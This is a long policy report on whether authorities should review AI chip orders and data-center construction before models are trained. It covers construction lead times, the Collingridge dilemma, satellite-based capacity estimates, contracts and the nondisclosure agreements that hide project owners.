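# Reviewing AI chip orders and data-center construction before any model exists

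## What is decided when AI infrastructure is ordered?

AI infrastructure consists of the specialised chips that run AI models, the buildings that house the chips, and the electricity and cooling they need. Companies commit to it one to several years before they train the models that will use it. Early review is the idea that a public authority should examine those commitments when companies make them, and should have the power to approve, refuse or delay a project or attach conditions to it.

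The size of an AI infrastructure order sets an upper limit on the size of the model. Reviewing orders is appealing because it lets an authority influence the model before anyone can misuse, steal or release it. But the authority would have to decide before the model exists, when nobody, including the company placing the order, can confidently predict what the model will be able to do.

### From purchase order to released model

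A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A single general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and answer scientific questions. Developing a frontier model starts with the infrastructure stage, in which companies order chips and build data centers before they plan any particular model in detail. A developer, or a cloud company that will rent computers to the developer, orders accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). It also signs contracts for power and buys or leases a site.

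Contractors then build the data center. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centers. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid coolant across the chips. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will need about a gigawatt, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that the site will cost $32 billion for construction and computing equipment and take around two years to build.

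When enough accelerators are working, the developer can begin a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, software shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when its answers are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the network acquires a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Post-training refines the result with narrower examples and rewards for good answers. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specification. There are no trained weights to test until pre-training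 is under way.

After that, the developer combines the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, and either releases it or keeps it for internal use. Running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks is called inference, which also needs accelerators, often in the same buildings. The stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* begin with collecting training data and include no step for ordering chips or building sites, so they leave out the point at which companies commit the money.

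### Why developers order so much compute

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. For a training run the sum is a plain multiplication:

compute = number of accelerators × rated FLOP per second of each × seconds of running × share of the rated speed achieved in practice

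An order for chips settles the first two terms. Within limits, the developer can still train for longer or use the chips more efficiently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its frontier model of 2023, on 25,000 GPUs with a combined rating of about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates Abilene at 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second, over 250 times as much. If a company used the whole site for 90 days at a third of its rated speed (both illustrative assumptions), the training run would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

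That run may never happen. The company could split the site among a dozen smaller models or use all of it for inference. Epoch AI notes that even after construction, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute. An infrastructure order sets an upper limit on compute, but very different models could be built within that limit.

Developers pay for infrastructure that can support much larger training runs because increasing their size has worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, advances in capability over the past decade came largely from larger training runs, with bigger models, more data and more computation. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Two more years at that pace would multiply it by 25. A run like Grok 4's, which used the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, would then need the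 equivalent of about 2.5 million, or somewhat fewer if runs get longer. A company that expects the trend to continue, and expects its rivals to follow it, has to order chips and data centers for models that its researchers have not yet designed.

Since the start of 2025, more of the gains in AI capability have come from post-training and from inference, where "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Both use accelerators, so the case for building AI infrastructure remains, but a large pre-training run is now weaker evidence that a model will be capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that large pre-training runs had made the field easier for regulators to follow, because they could watch a few big companies and leave ordinary users alone. That advantage shrinks if capability comes increasingly from other sources.

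To estimate how much extra compute improves a model, researchers need a measure of capability, and a common one is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent can complete with a stated reliability. An agent is a model equipped to act through tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. METR predicts that a model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours will complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. They estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the frontier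 time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By October 2026, some models had horizons above 16 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) left them out when fitting its trend line.

*The Customer Is the Builder* states that the time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended. Equal multiples of it are also not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as difficult for the AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A promise that a future data center will deliver "ten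 times the time horizon" would mean little without the starting point.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarizes two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects: people must know that the technology has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. These conditions are rarely met together. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in Collingridge's words.

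His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, and governments could easily have changed how it was used, but nobody could foresee smog or the harm from leaded gasoline. Now everyone can see the damage, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car.

Writers on AI usually apply the dilemma at the point of use. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) applies it to the steady deployment of AI in critical services, where people may recognise harm only after it is significant. Both halves of the dilemma are more extreme at the infrastructure stage. An official in 1908 could at least have tried out a car, but when a company orders chips there is no model to try, and the developer may not have chosen the training data or even the method.

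Intervening at this stage is physically about as simple as it will ever be. A planning board can withhold a permit, and a utility can refuse a connection. The chip supply can also be controlled at a few points. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end chips. Large sites are also hard to hide, since their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images.

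A decision about AI infrastructure that is simple at first can still be expensive, and it becomes harder later. Collingridge looked for features that make a technology hard to correct after a mistake. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) lists them as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A gigawatt data center has all of these features. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in the energy industry, in which suppliers build for a generous forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the new supply, and the forecast comes true. If AI follows the same course, refusing the second site will be harder than refusing the first, because customers will already have arranged their work around what the first one provides.

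Croy thought that Collingridge had overstated how little people know about a new technology's consequences. For most technologies, he argued, people are somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing too late. As a counter-example, he said that people could forecast the consequences of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908. How well people can forecast the consequences of the next frontier model depends on which of the two cars it resembles. It will be larger than any model before it, but researchers have tested its predecessors at length.

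People who favour acting under such uncertainty often appeal to the precautionary principle, which supports protective action before science has established that harm will follow. Versions of the principle differ in how serious the possible harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and whether action is permitted or required.

### Model risk and local harms

A proposed AI data center raises two separate concerns, model risk and local harms. Model risk is the danger from what a trained model could do, or help someone do, anywhere in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, though it judges that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control. Local harms come from the building itself, whose neighbours may face higher electricity bills, pressure on water supplies, noise,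 heat and air pollution.

Collingridge's problem barely applies to local harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that many effects of a new technology travel through flows of energy and material that scientists already understand. An engineer can estimate the load on the grid, the water lost to evaporation and the exhaust from backup generators without knowing what the chips will calculate. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use about 1 percent of US power and could use 5 percent of the country's electricity generation in 2027, with sharper effects where energy is scarce. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and model risk belongs in that category.

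Local complaints and model risk also need different remedies. A developer can address complaints about water by changing the cooling system, and complaints about bills by paying for its own power plant, but neither makes the resulting model safer. Moving the site a hundred miles spares one town without reducing model risk. A local refusal may not even stop the project. City leaders in Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large complex in 2025, but a revised version is going ahead on the same land, which remains outside the city's boundary. Steller (2026) describes the case in *Data center opposition is about gaining some control*, published in the *Arizona Daily Star*, and acknowledges that opposition is partly about AI itself. He calls data centers a "pinch point", where the public has leverage that it lacks over the models.

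Campaigns tend to combine objections to a data center's local impacts with concerns about AI itself. When a San Francisco supervisor proposed a 45-day halt to new data centers in September 2026, he said that nobody knew their impacts on the community, and a resident beside him cited AI executives who want to slow the technology down (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco supervisor seeks moratorium on new data centers*). Combining the two may work well politically, but the reasoning needs care, because a finding that a site would drain an aquifer is no evidence about the model, and the model's safety would not reduce the site's water use.

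### What the case for early review has to establish

For model risk, the case rests on several claims that can fail separately.

Early review assumes that companies fix the scale of their compute when they order chips and plan data centers. If a developer could double its compute within weeks by renting machines, an authority that studied only its building plans would miss much of the compute available to the developer.

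Another view is that almost nothing is known when the infrastructure is ordered. Opponents of review use this claim to argue that the authority would have no grounds for refusing anyone. Some supporters use it too, because they think precaution is meant for cases where a harm may be severe but little is known about it. Those who agree with Croy that prediction comes in degrees will want to know how good the predictions are before siding with either group.

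Early review also assumes that limiting scale limits danger. Barnett, who favours restraint, cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A limit on compute could therefore cause a serious delay or only a brief one. Developers held to a tenth of the compute they wanted would make up the difference in about two years at the low end of that range, and in under seven months at the high end.

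Review at this stage offers a chance to prevent a dangerous model from being trained. Later tests on a finished model do not reliably predict how it will behave in real use, a weakness the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Barnett argues that preventing the training is also far easier than containing the model afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. The weights of the leading openly available models come to about one terabyte, which anyone can copy, and a government that deleted a dangerous model could probably not prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Containing such a model would therefore mean watching small clusters everywhere.

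That is a strong reason to act before training, but training starts well after the infrastructure stage. The regime that Barnett describes forbids training runs above a set amount of compute and steers new chips into monitored data centers, which may keep running existing models. An inspector who arrived a week before a training run could also stop it, and would have an actual training plan to review. Supporters of earlier review have to explain why that would be too late. They might argue that a government will find it hard to idle a $32 billion site that it allowed a company to build. They might also cite Barnett's view that governments can track chips much more easily as they leave the factory than after they have been sold and dispersed.

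## How far ahead is the scale of future models fixed?

A developer can rent a few hundred accelerators within days. If it needs more chips than the world's factories can make, someone has to build another factory, which takes four to five years. Most of the commitments behind a frontier model have lead times between these two. The earlier and more firmly companies make them, the more notice an authority would get of a larger model.

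### Lead times, from rented chips to new factories

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long each kind of commitment takes to deliver and how much a developer would be investing in compute when that commitment became its main obstacle.

| Main obstacle | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
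| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time, and Google Cloud needs no more than three days' notice. A thousand H100s running for two months would supply roughly 10^24 FLOP, about as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much, so the chips available to rent at short notice are not enough to train a frontier model.

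Orders for tens of thousands of GPUs take tens of weeks to arrive. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. Beyond that, a developer usually needs a new building, and a building of that size needs its own power arrangements.

Epoch AI allows two to three years to build a large power plant, near the low end of the two to six years that the biggest US plants have taken. Connecting to the grid can take longer. In 2024, new US generating projects above 20 megawatts (MW) waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, then another 35 months before they began operating, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). Delivery of large transformers in North America takes more than two years. Quartz (2026) reports that new transmission lines take five to ten years, compared with 18 to 36 months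 for the data center they would serve. Many developers therefore generate their own electricity. At least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, the $500 billion building program of OpenAI and its partners, will burn gas on site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

Chip factories set the outermost limit. ASML, which makes most of the specialised equipment, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and the factory then has to install it and get production running well. A new factory also takes about three years to build, plus time for permits. But a factory supplies many customers, so when TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, decides to expand, it raises the limit for the whole industry. Nobody can tell from the decision which developer will get the chips.

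Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by around a year. In its table, the lead time grows from nothing at $30 million to about four and a half years at $300 billion, an average of just over a year for each of the four tenfold steps. Much of the increase comes from the last step, which includes building a new chip factory. Without the factory, the average is closer to ten months. If the pattern holds, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, compared with 2030 if spending is simply extrapolated.

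Epoch AI was confident that lead times grow with scale but unsure by how much. It said each tenfold increase in scale might add only 4 months instead of 8, and even 8 is lower than the "around a year" it gives earlier in the same analysis. A determined government could shorten the schedule by spending more. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and automation might speed up construction.

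### How long recent sites took

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has already beaten the table. It finished Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in Memphis, in 122 days, when projects of that scale normally take one to two years. It then built a much larger site in the same city, which allows a rough check on the estimate of a year per tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated log of the second build, has workers clearing land at the end of February 2025, next to a building that already stood there. By mid-October the site had computing power equal to 278,000 H100s. By mid-June 2026 it had the equivalent of 1.11 million, about eleven times the original Colossus, and had taken about eleven months longer. That is one pair of projects from an unusually fast builder, but it fits a year per tenfold increase much better than four months.

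At the sites Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt (GW) of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Facility power includes cooling and lighting as well as IT power, which is the power for the computing hardware. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five sites that would probably reach a gigawatt during 2026.

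| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What later estimates imply |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | reached between 9 February and 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | reached between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | about 0.76 GW in November 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | under 0.6 GW in November 2026 |
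| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | reached between 23 May and 6 November 2026 |

The last column converts IT power to facility power with Epoch AI's default multipliers, 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so Fayetteville may be nearer a gigawatt than the table shows. In mid-2026 Epoch AI ranked Prometheus as the largest AI data center in the world, but by late November Prometheus was missing from its top five, and the fifth-place site, in Malaysia, had 473 MW of IT power. Epoch AI appears to have revised its estimate for Prometheus downwards.

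Even so, four of the five sites seem to have missed the month Epoch AI forecast for them, although it made the forecasts only two to eight months ahead, with construction well under way. All five now have working accelerators. An authority relying on such forecasts in late 2025 would have correctly identified which sites were coming, but would often have had the wrong dates.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used the same tracker to estimate how long US sites typically take to open. As of April 2026, it listed 23 US sites, 20 of them with a start date. For those 20, they measured the time from the start of the project to the actual or planned opening of its first phase. Sites that relied mainly on their own power averaged 13 months, and sites that relied on the grid averaged 25.

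They then raised the estimates to 18 and 30 months, partly because some of the 20 projects had opened in 2024 and 2025, before the queue for grid connections reached its current length. Epoch AI may also be more likely to track unusually large and fast projects. The first Colossus was a poor guide to other sites, because xAI had used mobile gas generators and run turbines before it had formal air permits. Industry sources quoted 12 to 18 months for sites with their own power, and the Carnegie team preferred to err on the side of caution. They added the extra five months by judgement rather than by formula. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in the US figures and less in those for other countries, which range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany.

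These numbers have different endpoints. The Carnegie estimates end when the first phase of a 100 MW site is working, with a full year of installation still to follow. The range of 1 to 3.6 years ends at a full gigawatt. Neither includes the months a company spends looking for land, negotiating for power and applying for its first permits, so construction times understate how early a company starts to commit itself. The data center company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW site there.

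By November 2026, New Carlisle was the largest site that Epoch AI tracked, with 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* also lists the capacities that companies are building towards for 2028, including 2,263 MW at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 1,925 MW at New Carlisle and 1,750 MW at Stargate's New Mexico site.

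### What the contracts bind a company to

A company can cancel a plan even if the lead time is long. For example, it can announce a site three years before it is due to open, abandon it two years later, and lose little money if it has spent little by then.

Much of the money is spent late. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs about $12 billion in land, buildings and utility works and $26 billion in servers and networking. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that suppliers usually deliver the chips at the end of construction, so a project that runs late may have little capital tied up. They add that this could change if operators sign longer contracts with chip designers and fix the delivery dates. Chips could then sit in a warehouse while the building waits for electricity. The order of spending matters to a government because stopping a one-gigawatt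 site before the chips arrive would strand at most about a third of the investment. After that, the owner has $38 billion at stake, though it could still move or sell the chips.

Building contracts can let a developer stop partway through a project. *Pop goes the compute?* (Owen, 2026), a London lawyer's advice to data-center developers, recommends buying a project in stages. The developer first pays for design work and surveys, then for site preparation and utility connections, and decides after each stage whether to continue. The paper also recommends a clause that lets the developer cancel for its own convenience, perhaps paying no more than the contractor's cost of leaving the site and a modest share of its lost profit. Contractors ask for more. Equipment with long waits allows less flexibility, and a developer may have to place binding orders for transformers, generators and chillers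 before it commits to the main building work.

A power contract can be harder to leave. A utility that builds a substation for one customer may have to bear the cost if the customer never turns up. Under a minimum-payment contract, the customer pays for a set share of the capacity it has reserved, whether it uses that capacity or not. Terms differ, but with an 80 percent minimum, for example, a company that reserved 1,000 MW and drew only 500 would still pay for 800. Such a clause discourages speculative requests, which are a problem for utilities. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers" whose backers have sought electricity without firm plans to build.

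Companies that generate their own power commit to generating equipment instead. According to the data firm Cleanview, SpaceXAI's main turbine supplier has committed about 1.14 GW of rental turbines to it, two-thirds of the supplier's order book, and SpaceXAI has ordered another 1.9 GW of gas turbines from a Korean manufacturer. Some of SpaceXAI's turbines are mobile, so a turbine order is weaker evidence about a particular site than a substation is.

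A chip purchase commitment obliges the buyer to take and pay for a given quantity by a given date, or to pay a penalty for cancelling. It doesn't determine which building the chips will go in, because they can run anywhere with suitable power and cooling. The final delivery gives little warning before the chips are in use. When Epoch AI has to guess which chips a site contains, it assumes that they start running about three months after their sale.

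Leases affect both whether a site gets built and who uses it. Owen explains that developers typically pay only the early costs themselves and raise most of the rest from investors, who rely on the rent that tenants are expected to pay. A signed tenant therefore makes construction more likely. Cleanview lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as paying SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month through 2029. A tenant paying that much has good reason to keep the accelerators busy with training or inference.

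### Projects that shrank, stalled or changed hands

OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion in Abilene made little difference to what is being built there. OpenAI had planned to expand the site from 1.2 to 2.1 GW but directed the extra capacity to other locations instead. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so the combined plan still comes to 2.1 GW. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's part to open in September 2027. Reviewers who had approved the expansion based on OpenAI's safety record would have needed to assess Microsoft instead.

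xAI needed the original Colossus data center to train Grok 3, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists Anthropic as the site's user. Anthropic also shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes AI programming software. If a regulator had asked in 2024 what the first site was for, an honest answer could have been out of date two years later.

A conventional data center can also become an AI one. GlobeSt reports that Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data center and that Meta switched it to frontier AI only in early 2025, with plans to raise its power from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW. An authority that reviewed only new AI data centers would have had no reason to look at it for its first eight years.

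Construction schedules can slip or move earlier. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, yet the site is now first on Epoch AI's list of planned capacity. OpenAI said its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but by April 2026 Epoch AI expected the Texas site, which has most of that capacity, to be finished only in late 2028. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, was expected to open in late 2029 or 2030, but its completion date in the November 2026 ranking is 2028.

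None of these projects was cancelled, partly because Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. Most cancelled projects are dropped before that point and can only be found by looking at announcements.

### Announced capacity and capacity under construction

The Gradient Flow newsletter article *12 GW announced. 5 GW under construction. What happens next?* puts US data-center capacity announced for 2026 at roughly 12 GW, of which only about 5 GW is under construction. The share under construction is smaller for later years. Archdesk, a construction-software company, cites similar figures from the research firm Sightline Climate, with about 16 GW due in 2026 across some 140 projects and about 5 GW under construction. Both 5 GW figures may come from the same data, so they can't be counted as independent confirmation.

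SynMax, which sells construction forecasts, found a larger drop. Developers once said that nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, would come online in 2026. SynMax now thinks about 200 projects and 10 GW are likely. All these counts include many data centers that will never train a frontier model, and two of the three come from companies with something to sell. Still, in all three, well over half of what developers announce for a given year is either delayed beyond that year or never completed.

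Part of the gap comes from the word "capacity". Gradient Flow points out that it can mean land on which a developer holds an option, a site with a permit, an empty shell, reserved electricity, a hall with the power switched on, or racks already earning money. The same total may therefore include a gigawatt announced in a press release about an option on farmland and a gigawatt at a site where satellite images show working chillers.

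Early review therefore involves a trade-off between advance notice and wasted effort. An authority that examined every announcement would get the most notice, but would spend most of its effort on projects that will not open on time, if at all. If it waited for groundbreaking, it would review far fewer proposals, and much more serious ones. It would then have between one and three and a half years before the site reached a gigawatt, and considerably less before the first accelerators started work, which took under eight months at Colossus 2.

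### What the ceiling covers

Construction limits the total compute at the largest sites, and that limit is visible roughly two years ahead. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the record for a single site to rise from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents that July to 2 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million, at Hyperion, in January 2028. At a third of its rated speed for 90 days, as assumed earlier for Abilene, Hyperion could support a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, around forty times the compute used to train Grok 4.

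This limit applies to a single site, and a developer could exceed it by linking several. The seven Stargate locations alone will have the equivalent of 20 million H100s if OpenAI's partners finish them as planned. The tracker also covers only an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

Whether a developer could avoid a review by renting therefore depends on how much compute it needs. Nobody can rent a million accelerators through a cloud company's website on three days' notice. But Anthropic gained the use of Colossus, with the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s, through a deal with a competitor that had already built it. The deal considerably increased Anthropic's share of the world's installed compute without adding to the total. Limits on construction can restrain that total, but an authority would also have to control leases to limit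 how much compute one company can use.

Training runs can also grow within the limit set by a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought that longer lead times would slow the growth of total compute first, and that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the total. A company that used a tenth of its accelerators for its biggest run could make the next one five times larger by using half of them, without ordering more chips.

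The owner may be unknown too. In the mid-2026 list, the site due to become the world's largest in November 2027 is a campus that the data-center company QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. It is supposed to hold the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s. Epoch AI names an owner and a user for most large sites but gives neither for this one.

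## What can be known about a model when its data center is ordered?

Epoch AI can estimate how many chips the Cedar Rapids campus will hold without knowing who will own or use them. The claim that almost nothing is known at the infrastructure stage combines separate questions about a site's size, its owner, how the owner will use it, and the capabilities and dangers of the resulting model. Outsiders can estimate the size fairly well. The owner is hard to identify mainly because companies keep the name secret. Nobody, including the owner, has reliable answers about the model.

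### Estimating a site's size from the air

Nearly all the electricity an AI data center draws becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it has to stand outdoors to release hot air or water vapour. Epoch AI measures sites by this equipment. To tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories, it looks for buildings with cooling units on the roof or along the walls, together with a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. When it knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched satellite images for a large area of cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site it had already identified in Indiana.

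The analysts then count the cooling units and their fans and measure how big they are. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those measurements into the heat each unit can remove. The power of the computing hardware follows:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

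Another formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and the network)

For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the overhead factor is 1.74 and each GPU can draw 1,200 watts, so Abilene's 824 MW would run about 395,000 GPUs. Epoch AI notes that Crusoe, which built the site, disclosed 50,000 GPUs for each of the eight buildings, or 400,000 in total. For most sites, nobody has disclosed the chips, so Epoch AI guesses the type from its records of which companies own which chips.

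Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as double the model's estimate. Epoch AI reports that its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true capacity, and between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value elsewhere. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. The factor of 1.4 that it gives for most of its power estimates is a safer guide to the likely error. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers.

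Some sites are harder to measure. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium accelerators but have no obvious fans outside. Data centers below 100 MW may escape notice, although together they could add up to a lot of compute. The method also works abroad, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 analysis of a Huawei site at Horinger in China. But Epoch AI uses permits to check its estimates, and outside the United States permits vary widely in what they contain and whether they are published.

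A more serious limitation for early review is that there are no cooling units to count when a company orders its chips. Until construction is under way, estimates depend on documents. An air-quality permit usually lists the backup generators and their capacity, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings. Epoch AI says it cannot see as far ahead where these documents are missing. An authority with the legal power to demand them would start with better information than Epoch AI has.

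Even when a data center's power is known, its compute is uncertain, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page projects that the site's IT power will rise by two-thirds, from 237 MW in 2026 to 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, while its compute will rise about four and a half times, from the equivalent of 199,000 H100s to 904,000. A permit that capped the site's power would still let its owner increase compute by installing each new generation of chips.

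### Who is behind the project

In Mason County, Kentucky, the size of a project became public before the customer's name did. Three men offered a farmer, Timothy Grosser, $10 million for 250 acres on behalf of a "Fortune 100 company" that they would not identify. They would tell him a limited amount about the project's purpose and timing only if he signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), and he refused. Records from a regional power cooperative later showed that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a 2.2 GW data center load by 2031. That is almost twice Abilene's facility power. When a neighbour and NBC News asked the county for documents about the project, officials refused under a state law that protects companies scouting for a location.

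*How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes NBC's review of more than 30 data-center proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which hold property for someone else. People can form such companies in states such as Delaware and Nevada without disclosing who owns them (Quartz, 2026). NBC's cases may lean towards projects that had already caused trouble, but NDAs were also common in a Virginia survey. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a colleague found them in at least 25 of the 31 cases they examined, and Bonds thinks the true number is higher.

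The secrecy can outlast several official decisions. Wisconsin Watch reconstructed how Meta's $1 billion data center came to Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The city's development corporation signs an NDA with Balloonist LLC, which mentions neither Meta nor a data center |
| July 2024 | The council votes 12–0 for an agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC |
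| November 2024 | The council creates a special tax district to help fund the project |
| February 2025 | The development corporation announces a "potential data center project" by an unnamed company |
| April 2025 | A news report identifies Meta as the likely company |
| December 2025 | Meta confirms its involvement |

The first public mention of a data center came fourteen months after the NDA, and Meta gave its name ten months after that. Elsewhere, the public may not learn that a project is a data center even from an environmental review. Kathryn Hoffman, who heads a Minnesota environmental group, told NBC that cities there often leave the words "data center" out of their review documents and use a process designed for smaller projects such as strip malls.

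Officials often know more than the public. Kenosha, also in Wisconsin, signed its NDA with Microsoft itself. In Pennsylvania, Spotlight PA (2026) found that officials ranging from township supervisors to a state cabinet secretary had signed agreements with developers such as Amazon Web Services. Susan Bourgeois, the head of Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that NDAs make her agency more open, because companies will talk to more people if those people have signed. But those who sign can't share what they learn with those who haven't. Type Investigations (2026) reports that Louisiana's agreements forbid officials to name the company and that projects go by code names. A state representative there learned of an Amazon data center in his district only when it was announced. In Arizona, county officials had signed an NDA over the Tucson complex, an Amazon project, but leaders of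 the city whose utilities were to supply its water and power heard about it late.

Companies give two main reasons for secrecy. They do not want competitors to learn where and how fast they are building, and securities law may require a publicly traded company to keep a major new project confidential. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data-center company Applied Digital, gives the second reason but concedes that NDAs feel "sneaky to people". These are reasons not to publish the information, but they would not stop a company from giving it in confidence to an authority bound to protect it, as companies already do with local officials.

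Some companies and governments have also begun to abandon nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for data-center projects. According to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*, Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments where it builds. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's governor banned them in August for data-center projects handled by agencies under his control. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana negotiated a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the land, water and power agreements on its website. An authority could therefore learn fairly easily who owns a project if the law entitled it to ask.

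### What the chips will be used for

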